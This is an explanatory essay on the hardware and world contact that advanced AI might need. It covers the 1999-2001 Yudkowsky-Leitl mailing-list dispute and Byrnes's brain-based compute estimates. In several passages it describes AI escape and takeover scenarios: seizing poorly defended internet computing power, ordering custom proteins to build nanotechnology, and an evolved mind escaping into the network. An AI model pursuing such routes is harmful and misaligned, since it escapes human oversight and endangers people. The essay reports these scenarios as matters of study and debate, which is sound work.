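# Does advanced AI need many processors and a live connection to the world, and how does the answer change the risk?

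## Two questions about hardware and contact with the world

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that needs a computer to run on. Most AI systems also need data to learn from, such as text, pictures, game moves or experimental results. People who study the dangers of advanced AI have long disagreed about how much computing power and data a system would need to outperform humans at most intellectual work. Some expect a good design on a modest computer to be enough, while others expect such a system to need many processors and a lot of practice in the real world.

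The disagreement reflects two pictures of how a dangerous AI might arise. In the closed-room picture, a small team writes a program that can improve its own design and leaves it running on a few machines. Each improvement makes the next easier to find, and the program surpasses human ability before anyone outside the room has heard of it. In the industrial picture, a company buys tens of thousands of chips, signs power contracts and connects its system to customers, laboratories and markets so that it can learn from their responses. The system's ability grows in stages, and suppliers, customers and rivals see some of that growth as it happens.

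A planner trying to prevent a catastrophe would spend the budget differently depending on whether the danger is likely to come from a closed room or from industry. If it comes from a closed room, chip sales and electricity bills reveal little, because a few machines look like any others. The planner would want a theory of safe design before anyone starts the program, some restraint in publishing the key methods, and very strong isolation of the system. If the danger comes from industry, the planner can count chips, inspect data centres, license the largest projects and study the faults of each version before its successor goes into service. Isolating a system of this kind would also stop it learning, because it learns from the world.

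Both pictures link the amount of hardware to the amount of contact with the world. The two can vary independently, and most of the terms below are meant to distinguish them.

### Machines that improve machines

Both pictures get their urgency from an argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

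Good, a British statistician, expected computer pulses to become perhaps a million times faster than the brain's. But because the brain has billions of neurons working at once, he thought it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts active together. A machine made of reliable parts might need less parallelism, since the brain must spend part of its effort on redundancy to make up for unreliable neurons. He also wrote that the machine's artificial neural network must be well integrated with its "sensorium and motorium", meaning its input and output. It could then learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child. He did not settle whether that experience must come live from the world or whether a good imitation would be enough.

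An *intelligence explosion*, in current usage, is AI progress that becomes dramatically faster because AI does the research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe it as years of advances compressed into months or less. An example would be five years' worth of progress arriving in six months because AI systems designed and ran the experiments.

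In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI improves AI, including itself or its successors, and the better AI does the next round. This process might produce an intelligence explosion. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly, to cover both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system. He also includes cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By this definition, a company that has its current model write training code for the next one is already practicing recursive self-improvement, even if no explosion follows.

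A *seed AI* is a hypothetical early AI that can improve its own design, with each improvement making the next easier. For example, a program might rewrite its own search routine, then use the faster routine to look for further rewrites. In the mailing-list message *Re: AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have coined the term and described a system that repeatedly redesigns itself until it reaches either the limits of the available hardware or the intelligence needed to create nanotechnology. In this description, hardware limits how far the process can go, but the amount needed to start it is left open. Mailing-list participants argued over that amount from 1999 to 2001.

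Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguished an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which ever more matter is turned into computers of fixed efficiency. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction for the near term between software and hardware. A company can put a better AI system back to work on research almost immediately, but better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. He shows that growth cannot approach a vertical asymptote, reaching infinity on a finite date, unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Waiting for new chips or for results from the outside world makes the generation time longer.

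### What "many processors" means

A *processor* is any chip that does computing, such as the main chip in a laptop or a data-centre chip that does only AI arithmetic. Texts from around 2000 use the term CPU (central processing unit), which is the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer. AI now runs mostly on accelerators, which perform very large numbers of simple calculations at once. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) names the two main kinds as GPUs (graphics processing units, which began as chips for drawing images) and TPUs (tensor processing units, designed by Google).

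In 2000, building massively parallel hardware on a budget meant wiring many CPUs together, usually as a Beowulf cluster, a network of ordinary computers sharing one job. Eugene Leitl (2001), in *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, estimated that such clusters could scale to several thousand machines before power, air conditioning and failing parts became problems. He thought they were still far too slow for AI. In a message that Charles Hixson quoted the same day, Leitl had written that an intelligent system would use "lots of massively parallel hardware", because a primate brain has a lot going on. Others on the list had smaller systems in mind. *The Dazzle Effect*, a message of August 2001, recalled a projection that a seed AI would need at least 32 processors running at 2 GHz, and priced a rack of 64 such machines at under $20,000.

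Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) put the fastest single machine of the day at 1.5 trillion operations a second. The US government had ordered a machine twice as fast for $94 million. One Nvidia H100, an accelerator that became a standard unit for counting AI hardware, performs roughly a thousand trillion operations a second, though on less precise numbers. One modern chip is therefore faster at raw arithmetic than the "many CPUs" of 2000.

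By the old phrase, Leitl meant a parallel machine close to the limit of what an organisation could build, power and cool, with thousands of parts exchanging results. Today a data centre full of accelerators fits that description. The scale has grown greatly, and the research organisation Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. "Many" in an older text could refer to chips, arithmetic or money, so it helps to check which the writer was counting.

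Counting arithmetic operations makes it easier to compare computing across decades. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.1, and *FLOP/s* is the number of these operations done per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats FLOP as a stock and FLOP/s as a flow. A machine running at one petaFLOP/s, or 10^15 operations a second, performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day.

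*Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, as distinct from the FLOP/s needed to run it afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have now likely exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A single chip working at 10^15 FLOP/s would need more than 3,000 years for that. Ten thousand of them would need a little under four months running at full speed without pause, which real clusters do not manage. In principle, a developer could use far fewer chips and wait longer, but at this scale the wait would be impractical.

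The total also depends on *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. It rises as methods and data improve. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), based on an estimated threefold gain per year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two to six times a year. Any figure for the hardware that a given ability requires should therefore include a date.

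A large jump in efficiency could produce a *hardware overhang*, in which far more computing power already exists than a new AI method needs, so whoever owns the hardware can scale the method up at once. A laboratory that owns 100,000 chips and discovers a method needing only 100 could start a thousand copies the same day. *Re: The Dazzle Effect*, a reply in the 2001 thread, gave an early version of this idea, arguing that any profitable business could already assemble enough hardware to start developing AI if it knew what it was doing.

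### Discovering, training and running

That "if" shows why the hardware question needs splitting. Someone has to find the method, use it to produce a working system, and then run the system, and each step has its own hardware requirements.

*Discovering* a method means trying things, most of which fail. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge allowed that a mind might run on weak hardware if its makers accepted a slow one, but he expected the search for the software to take more computing power than a brain has. The evidence since then is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 innovations and finds that 9 of them used negligible computation in their experiments. For the rest, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Part of that growth probably came from researchers having more hardware available, as the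 study acknowledges. The computation used in any project is only an upper limit on what the project needed.

Training a model can cost far less than the research that precedes it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which around $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. These figures cover one company in one year, but they suggest that a competitor who learns what worked could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost.

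The hardware needed to *run* a finished system varies most of all, because it depends on how many copies run and for whom. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion running its models in 2024, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI, because a great many people were using them at once. But a single copy of a good model can be small. According to Epoch AI, open models, whose files anyone can download, come in versions that fit on a personal computer and match the best systems of less than a year earlier. Yudkowsky went further in April 2000, arguing that even a human-level AI running a million times too slowly would be worth having, because it could rewrite its own code and would run faster on the next year's machines.

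### Learning and acting

Contact needs a division of its own, between what a system needs in order to learn and what it needs in order to act.

A *live interface* is a connection through which a system receives data from the world, acts on the world and receives the results as they happen. For example, a share-trading program reads prices, places orders and tracks how the market responds. *Isolated development* means building a system without such a connection, using stored data, simulation or the system's own output. For example, a chess program can improve by playing itself on a computer with no network connection.

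An AI system developed in isolation can still learn from stored text some of what other people have found out about the world. However, it cannot investigate new questions through its own observations or experiments. How much this matters depends on whether the system has a *verifier* that works without outside contact. A verifier is a program or procedure that reliably checks whether the system's answers are right. In chess, for instance, the rules determine whether a move gave checkmate. Chan and colleagues report that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of fast, checkable feedback, with models generating their own attempts and learning from which ones succeed. They suspect that fields such as biology may have to rely more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive.

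Acting on the world is separate from learning from it. A system that learned everything from stored text can still send emails if somebody connects it to a mail server. A system that learned chemistry from live laboratory results could later answer questions in a sealed building, where its only route to the outside is a person reading the screen.

The answers can differ widely for a single product, such as a translation app on a phone. Researchers found the method through years of experiments. A company then trained the model on a large cluster, using existing text. A traveller who has downloaded the app can translate a menu in flight mode, using the phone's one chip. The app needed no live connection to learn and needs none to translate, but it would need one to book a table.

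The same five questions therefore apply to every case from here on:

1. How much hardware did it take to discover the method?
2. How much did it take to train the system?
3. How much does it take to run it?
4. What contact with the world did the system need in order to learn?
5. What contact does it need in order to act?

The answers affect how quickly a system could improve itself, how much warning outsiders would have, whether a sealed environment would contain it, and what a regulator could measure. There are four combinations if we consider only the extremes of hardware and contact.

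| | Isolated | Connected |
|---|---|---|
| **Few processors** | A program develops or runs on a handful of machines, using only stored data, simulation or its own output. | A program on a handful of machines takes in fresh data from the world and can act there. |
| **Many processors** | A large cluster trains or runs a system that has no live link to anything outside. | A large cluster trains or runs a system that acts in the world and receives the results as they happen. |

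A system can be in different cells at different stages. The translation app was in the isolated, many-processor cell while the company trained it, and it moved to the isolated, few-processor cell once it was on the phone.

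## The mailing-list dispute of 1999 to 2001 over seed AI hardware

The Extropians list was an email forum for people who expected technology to remove most of the limits on human life. From 1999 to 2001 two regulars, Yudkowsky and Leitl, argued on and off about whether a small team could build a seed AI with the computers of the day. Yudkowsky wanted to build one, and by 2001 he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Leitl, who wrote from a Munich university address, thought Yudkowsky had picked a method that could not work and was counting on far too little hardware. They argued across many posts, several of them replies to other people, and neither kept to one figure for long.

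### Moravec's case for raw power

The complaint that AI lacked hardware was by then about 25 years old. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, the robotics researcher Moravec (1976) found that the computers at the big AI laboratories were about a million times too weak to match the nervous systems of intelligent animals, and he blamed this gap for the field's disappointing results. Brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, he wrote, but no existing machine could run them, so researchers spent their time looking for methods that needed less computing power and might not exist.

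He compared developing AI to early flight. An inventor with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and people learn aerodynamics faster once some bad aeroplanes are flying. He argued that more computing power would similarly let AI researchers run rival schemes side by side and see which ones worked. The resulting clumsy programs would then help to improve themselves. In his view, hardware matters first for discovering the method and only later for running the result.

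Moravec also estimated the cost. The cost of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected a hundredfold drop in the next five because of the new market for microprocessors. A million dollars bought about a thousand small computers in 1976, and he calculated that by 1986 it would buy the equivalent of a million, the number he estimated would match a human. Unconnected computers would be of little use, so he spent much of the essay on a switching network that let any processor send a message to any other. At the faster of his two circuit speeds, a message would take one microsecond to arrive with about a thousand processors and three microseconds with a million.

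No computer in 1986 came close to human ability. Leitl took up both parts of the argument, that computing power was short and that the wiring mattered.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky thought that intelligence required a lot of computing power. In February 1999 someone asked the list whether a self-enhancing AI was possible on existing hardware. He answered that it was, if he could have every computer on the planet and enough time to write the software. He said that a "super-Beowulf", a large part of the internet working as one parallel machine, could run a seed AI immediately if anyone had the program. He gave 2010 as the date for an ordinary Beowulf cluster and 2020 as the earliest for a single supercomputer.

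In April 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that his current thinking was that a seed AI would need 10^15 FLOP/s in total, with each processor doing at least 10^9 operations a second and preferably 10^12, and at least 10^12 bytes of memory. That total would take a million processors at the minimum speed or a thousand at the preferred speed. He gave no derivation for these figures in the message, and he added that the hardware would arrive before the software.

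Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, replied that these totals might shrink once people understood what the system had to do. He had read about a $6 chip that did much of the object tracking that human vision does. He also suspected that the main requirement was to match the bandwidth between neurons, which a count of operations would not measure.

Yudkowsky wanted to start before the hardware was ready because he thought even a very slow AI would be worth having. A human-level program running a million times too slowly would take eleven and a half days to have a thought that takes a person one second. Yudkowsky argued that such a program could still rewrite its own code. It would also prove that somebody had solved the problem of intelligence, and it might persuade IBM or another funder to buy more machines. Its makers could give a copy on CD to Eric Drexler, the nanotechnology theorist,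 to run on the first nanocomputer. Yudkowsky suggested this because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology and feared it would not. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race.

When IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer project came up in December 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that any decent seed AI should be able to adapt itself to such a machine. But he saw a problem if programmers first needed that kind of hardware to get the seed to the point of rewriting its own low-level code, and a worse one if they needed it to work out the seed's design. This is Moravec's point about experiments, and Yudkowsky did not resolve it.

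Other people remembered a much smaller figure, the 32 processors at 2 GHz that came up on the list in August 2001. Charles Hixson thought he had read it in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's book-length paper of that June. Yudkowsky wrote that he had pulled the number "out of thin air" as an example, and had chosen it because people could already buy such a machine. It referred to the hardware for an AI under development and was not an estimate of what human equivalence would require. At one operation per clock tick, those 32 processors would do 64 billion operations a second, roughly one fifteen-thousandth of his figure from April 2000.

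In the same message, Yudkowsky accepted that hardware could stand in for understanding. If such a small machine were enough for human equivalence, he wrote, AI would probably exist already, "software problem or no". He thought that people who did not know what they were doing could still get an AI, but would probably need substantially more hardware than a human mind has. If the Moon were made of computronium (matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible), he doubted that he or Leitl would need even a week to evolve an AI on it by brute force. He disagreed with Leitl about whether programmers could ever understand enough to do without the extra hardware.

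### Either enough or irrelevant

In May 2001, another list member, Spike Jones, asked what would happen if somebody created a seed AI that year, and suggested that the world's computers were still too weak for a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky answered that only two outcomes were likely. Either the existing infrastructure would be sufficient for a rapid climb to superintelligence and nanotechnology, or the AI would "hum around" without any significant effect on society. Neither outcome would be a slow Singularity, meaning a gradual passage to machine superintelligence.

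He thought the internet already held enough poorly defended computing power for a mind beyond the human level, and that such a mind could then gain physical power by ordering custom proteins. Companies would make DNA to a customer's sequence and turn it into protein, so an AI that could predict how proteins fold could design molecular machinery and have the parts delivered by courier within three or four days. He called this slightly optimistic.

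The argument assumes that self-improvement has a tipping point. Above it, each gain brings in better code or more hardware, which makes the next gain possible, while below it the gains die out. If so, very few systems will stay near that point for long. However, the argument leaves out programs that do useful work but improve only when their makers improve them. Such programs could change an economy over years without passing the tipping point.

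It also assumes that the AI needs contact with the world only to act. The AI works out protein folding by thought, places its order and waits for the parcel. If its first design failed, it would have to learn from the failure and order again, and each attempt would add several days to what Ord calls the generation time. Yudkowsky's estimate allows little time for failed attempts.

### Why Leitl wanted to breed a mind

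Leitl believed that nobody would ever write an intelligent program by hand. In September 1999 he allowed that people could set the boundary conditions from which intelligence might emerge, but he wrote, "Coding it all by hand, never." A year later he gave a reason from scientific computing. In a typical simulation, he wrote, a fairly simple engine processes a huge amount of data again and again. Code makes up a few per cent of the whole, and most of what makes the simulation work is in the data. He expected a mind to be built the same way, with too much data for anyone to type in. He thought one could scan the data from an animal's brain or grow it by evolution. He had no hope for Cyc, a project in which programmers wrote down common-sense knowledge piece by piece, because he thought that even groups of people were not smart enough to finish the job.

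Yudkowsky's plan was close to the approach Leitl rejected. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) called for the parts of the AI to work first in isolation and then together to produce one "choreographed" thought, with the designers working out every step in advance.

Leitl's alternative was evolution, because it was the only general method that had demonstrably produced intelligence. But a random change to a computer program nearly always breaks it, so Leitl proposed to first evolve the mutation function, the program that changes other programs. Mutators that broke less code would survive and modify the rest of the population, including each other. After many rounds, the search would no longer be blind and could move on to harder goals.

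All those failed trials use computing power, and Yudkowsky had already objected on that ground in an earlier exchange. He doubted that anyone would have the power to run a thousand evolving seed AIs before having the power to build one that enhanced itself. The objection is sound if a person can design the self-enhancing AI. Leitl thought that no person could. If that is right, it does not matter that the designed AI would have needed less computing power.

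J. R. Molloy had argued on the list that the bottleneck was software, since plenty of people have normal brains but very few can do calculus. Leitl thought software and hardware were both bottlenecks. He wrote that below a certain amount of memory and speed, even provably optimal software would not go beyond human scale. He never gave a figure for that threshold; the closest he came was describing the machine he would have liked to buy.

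### The creature and its machine

The fullest account of the plan is a post of 6 October 2000. Leitl would give each evolving creature an input vector and an output vector, which are lists of numbers. The input vector carries sensor readings, and the output vector carries commands to the creature's muscles or motors. A network of automata sits between them. These are small units that each hold a state and can change the states of other units, including distant ones. A genome specifies how the units behave, how they form and drop connections, how the network is wired at birth and how the genome itself mutates. The network would grow as the creatures became less primitive, with what Leitl called "huge gobs of state".

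The two vectors were to be the creature's only interface to reality, "whether real or emulated". When Hixson suggested in 2001 that an AI could skip much of the work that a brain does for its body, Leitl was incredulous that anyone would leave out sensing and movement. He therefore thought an AI needed something to sense and something to move. But an emulated world could supply both, and the whole process would then count as isolated development on many processors. He did not say how rich the simulation would have to be. A richer one would leave fewer processors to run creatures.

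He chose digital signal processors (DSPs) for the machine, which are cheap chips made for jobs such as processing sound. He had worked out the cost more than a year earlier. In *COMP*, Leitl (1999) described a chip that did 600 million FLOP/s at its peak and had its own memory and six links for direct connections to neighbouring chips. He expected it to cost about $10 in bulk. A stack of some 4,000 would occupy a twentieth of a cubic metre, produce 17 kilowatts of heat and reach about 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, for around $50,000 in silicon. A million dollars would buy twenty stacks, or nearly 100,000 processors.

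That larger machine would have had about a twentieth of the arithmetic capacity that Yudkowsky specified in April 2000, and none of its chips would have met his minimum speed per processor. Leitl did not mind slow chips if there were enough of them and they could exchange data quickly.

Leitl's post of October 2000 applied the idea to Hugo de Garis's attempt to evolve circuits that would control a small robot, using custom-built hardware. Leitl thought the approach was smart but the hardware was puny. He wrote that de Garis could have afforded 10,000 to 100,000 linked processors if he had used DSPs. A module of 1,000 would fit into the space of a large desktop computer and hold about a gigabyte of memory on its chips. It could run a billion cells of a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell repeatedly updates its state based on the states of its neighbours.

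Leitl cared so much about links because of how the grid was divided among processors. Each processor updates one block of cells, and only the cells on the block's surface have to exchange data with neighboring blocks. In Leitl's module, a block measured about 100 cells along each side, so it held about a million cells, with fewer than 6 per cent on the surface. Adding processors therefore doesn't slow the others down, provided that exchanging surface data takes much less time than updating the interiors. Ordinary networking between PCs was too slow for this at fine grain, so Leitl preferred DSPs to a Beowulf cluster. He later wrote that clusters were great only for prototypes.

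Leitl (2001), in *AIs on the Internut*, considered the internet worse. He granted that it had plenty of hardware that somebody could divert to other uses, but its links were slow, with long delays, and it branched out from a backbone like a tree. He thought a mind would be better served by a dense local mesh with a few long-distance connections, which is roughly how he described the brain. He allowed that optical networks and reconfigurable chips might change his view in several decades.

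He had been more worried in October 2000, when he wrote that the Net as a whole was "certainly adequate" and that people had to secure it against worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Yudkowsky had moved in the opposite direction. In 1999 he thought a seed AI could work on the internet only after serious advances in the network, and only if the AI's first stages could write distributed software better than people do. By May 2001 he was treating the internet's spare computing power as immediately available.

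### Who was worth worrying about

Both men thought a runaway AI could end the human race. Leitl ranked it above grey goo, the scenario in which self-copying nanomachines consume everything. But their premises about hardware led them to quite different views of who might cause a runaway AI and when.

If a modest machine can start the process, a handful of programmers could cause or prevent the disaster, and nobody else may notice in time. Yudkowsky (2001) argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that an AI might go far past the human level very quickly by human standards, partly because it could add hardware. He concluded that designers should assume nobody could restrain it by force and should give it benevolent goals from the start. He expected the team to have a chance to check the AI before the final step, by watching how its goals behaved and whether it twisted their suggestions.

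Leitl's premise made the danger more distant and easier to see coming, but his remedy was much more violent. In September 2000 he said he was willing to "literally nuke individual facilities" if they posed a convincing threat. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, asked how Leitl could know better than the people running those facilities. He expected one group to create one mind, once, and would rather trust engineers who cared about the problem than bring in politics and force. Two days later he added that a mistaken attack would be deliberate murder. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Leitl's reasoning would entitle him to kill Leitl for slowing AI down.

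Hal Finney, another regular, questioned the premise they shared. He wrote that getting from evolved AI to catastrophe requires assuming that the process yields an AI at all, that the AI's self-improvement does not hit a bottleneck, that the AI wants to wipe out humans, and that it succeeds.

Leitl proposed no action for the time being. He did not expect the threat to become relevant for two or three decades, and he wanted the field left unregulated as long as nothing approached the danger threshold. But he asked the Singularity Institute to reconsider whether it would end up building what it intended, especially if it used evolutionary algorithms. Brian Atkins, its director, replied that the institute had no plans to use them.

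Leitl ended the post about DSPs by joking, with a winking face, that Yudkowsky was "below my radar screen" as long as he had no hardware of that calibre "and beyond (way beyond, actually)" and did not use such methods to breed a superintelligence. By Leitl's reasoning, Yudkowsky could not do much harm, because he had few processors and a method that Leitl considered sterile.

Leitl's hardware threshold has a weakness as a rule for deciding whom to watch. If hardware keeps improving while software stagnates, which is called a hardware overhang, a great many people will have been over the threshold for years before anything goes wrong. Leitl partly saw this himself. Three days earlier he had asked, "How much hardware will the average hacker have by 2020?" In May 2001 he described what might happen under those conditions. Somebody would spend enough computing time on evolving the mutation function,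 and it would suddenly become much better at its job. Leitl thought that a worm built on it could bring down the internet, which might do some good by forcing people to repair the security holes. If somebody used it to make a brain, the result could escape into the network. He strongly suggested not trying the experiment.

### How the predictions turned out

Yudkowsky was right that the hardware would come first, at least by the measure he chose. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008, and a single H100 now does about as many operations a second on less precise numbers. No seed AI existed when either arrived. The dates of 2010 and 2020 also passed without one, although 2020 was only meant as the earliest possible date. Developers reached today's level of ability by training models on many chips, not by choreographing thoughts in advance.

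Evidence since then goes against the claim that hardware is either sufficient for takeoff or irrelevant. Language models now write software, bring in large sums and help with research on their successors, but none has gone on to develop nanotechnology within a week. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that these are not seed AIs as he defined them, because people still decide on and pay for each round of improvement. But several machine intelligences have now changed society without taking off, which he thought in 2001 could not happen.

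Leitl was right about hand-coding. A modern model consists of a fairly short program and an enormous file of learned numbers, much like his description of scientific software. Training finds those numbers by adjusting them step by step in whatever direction reduces the model's errors, which is a far more efficient search than the mutation and selection he expected. A language model can also gain most of its knowledge from stored text, without the sensors and motors he considered essential.

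Leitl's offhand remarks about hardware have proved more accurate than his forecasts. He said he would be "very surprised" not to see primitive molecular circuitry within twenty years, but processors are still made of patterned silicon. In May 2001 he remarked that anyone who wanted the most computing for their money should invest in air conditioning, "a hall full of PCs" and plenty of high-capacity network switches. An AI data centre is much like this, with accelerators instead of PCs and the fast links between chips that he kept asking for.

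In October 2000 Leitl said an intelligence explosion was most likely slightly after 2020 and that he would be genuinely surprised if it had not happened by 2050, so his prediction is still open. The point about the radar screen has dated, because a thousand of the chips he priced in 1999 would peak at 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and an ordinary laptop can now do more than that.

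## The human brain and the claim that one graphics card is enough

Yudkowsky and Leitl both named hardware requirements without showing how they derived them. People who want to derive a figure usually start from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and is the only known example of the ability in question. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes used the brain to defend the closed-room picture after nearly everyone else in AI safety had given it up. He expects a small group to build a superintelligence with very little hardware and almost no warning. He uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field.

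### A learning method nobody has found

Byrnes thinks the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million small units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Nobody knows how it works. Dozens of theories explain the layers in incompatible ways, and none has led to a program that can do what a cortex does. But the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change them between the ancestors of chimpanzees and modern humans. Humans then invented farming, computers and rockets without further changes to the brain's design. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly compact learning method still to be discovered, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

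He thinks large language models lack it because their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which gives quick results but helps much less beyond what humans already know. His test is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Groups of people do this, but he expects language models never will. Later developments could disprove this premise more easily than his others, because language models have become much more capable since he wrote. If he is wrong, a method that needs less computing power may still exist, but language models could reach superintelligence first.

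Byrnes claims that the missing method could train a human-level system from scratch on roughly one consumer gaming card. He estimates that it would need 1,000 times less compute than the language models of 2022, using GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as his reference point. He also claims that developers would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research.

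Byrnes expects most of the labour to come before the count of person-years starts, while the method still looks like an academic curiosity. A brain-like system would not easily get human knowledge by imitation, so it would have to reach human understanding from scratch. He thinks any system able to do that could go further with more training and a little more engineering. He therefore expects a sharp takeoff even without recursive self-improvement, although better AI researchers, human or artificial, could shorten it further.

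### From spikes to FLOP/s

The hardware claim rests on an earlier post, Byrnes's (2023) *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, which asked what hardware it would take to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Byrnes built on Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts about how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would be enough to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software.

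An amount of computing power can be enough without being necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. You can count its bricks to learn how many would be enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer.

The method he trusts most counts signals between brain cells. A neuron fires by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre that ends in junctions with other neurons. These junctions are synapses. Each arrival of a spike at a synapse nudges the receiving neuron towards firing or away from it, and a computer imitating the brain would have to work out the size of that nudge. In his summary of the work, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith takes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike through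 a synapse:

- Low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- High end: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

Carlsmith thinks this range is large enough to cover the processing that determines whether a neuron fires, and probably learning too, though learning is a large source of uncertainty. The brain also signals in other ways, such as by slower chemical routes, but he expects these to add little to the total because they are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

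Other methods give wider ranges. Moravec estimated that the retina does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations a second, which scales up to between 10^12 and 10^15 for a whole brain. More recent neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire would scale up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s, but they may do far more arithmetic than the task requires. Carlsmith judges overall that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10^21.

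Byrnes prefers the bottom of the spike-counting range. He traced the figure of 10^15 synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and settled on 10^14. He also favours 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike, partly because one plausible model of what synapses do needs only AND and OR operations. These choices give about 10^13 FLOP/s.

Byrnes would then cut the figure further, perhaps by a factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's method would have no reason to simulate neurons. A laptop does vastly less work when it multiplies two numbers directly than when it simulates every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes also cites the Super Nintendo, a games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, but rougher imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz machines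 in the 1990s. He says he has no justification for the factor of 100 in particular.

Byrnes therefore treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2022, does 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. He gave a 75 per cent chance that a PC with one such card could run his von Neumann-level system at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a much higher requirement at the time. The median of 108 forecasts was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first AI to match humans, even though the standard in their question was lower than von Neumann's level.

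Byrnes's bound and Carlsmith's best guess differ by a factor of ten, which is small for this subject. Concluding from a FLOP/s figure that a particular card is enough is harder to defend. Carlsmith warns against doing so because a computer also has to store the necessary information and move it to where the arithmetic happens.

### How much a mind has to store

Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times more than a gaming card holds. In 2023 Byrnes estimated that the useful content of an adult brain is far smaller, at 10 gigabytes or less.

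He reached this by comparing the brain with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He supposed that GPT-3 could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes, and that it contained about 100 times more knowledge of subjects like grammar, gossip and insect biology than any one person has. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up about 1 gigabyte. He guessed that it occupies a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also store about 10 gigabytes.

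This means the brain uses about 1,000 synapses for each bit. Byrnes thinks this is because synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in many calculations needs many synapses. In the visual cortex, for example, hundreds of thousands of small patches probably each learn separately to detect edges. A program can instead store one edge detector and apply it to every part of an image.

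In June 2024 Byrnes corrected the estimate after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He now felt more comfortable with a limit of 100 gigabytes and said that the change had little effect on his conclusion. It does affect the claim that one card is enough, because an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Five cards could hold 100 gigabytes, or one card could load data as needed from the PC's slower main memory. The card reads its own memory at about 1,000 gigabytes a second, enough to go through 10 gigabytes 100 times a second but 100 gigabytes only 10 times. Byrnes expects most memories to be inactive at any given moment, in which case the system would rarely need to read them all. Five gaming cards are still easy to buy, so the correction affects the risk less than it affects the claim about one card.

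### Sparse brains and dense chips

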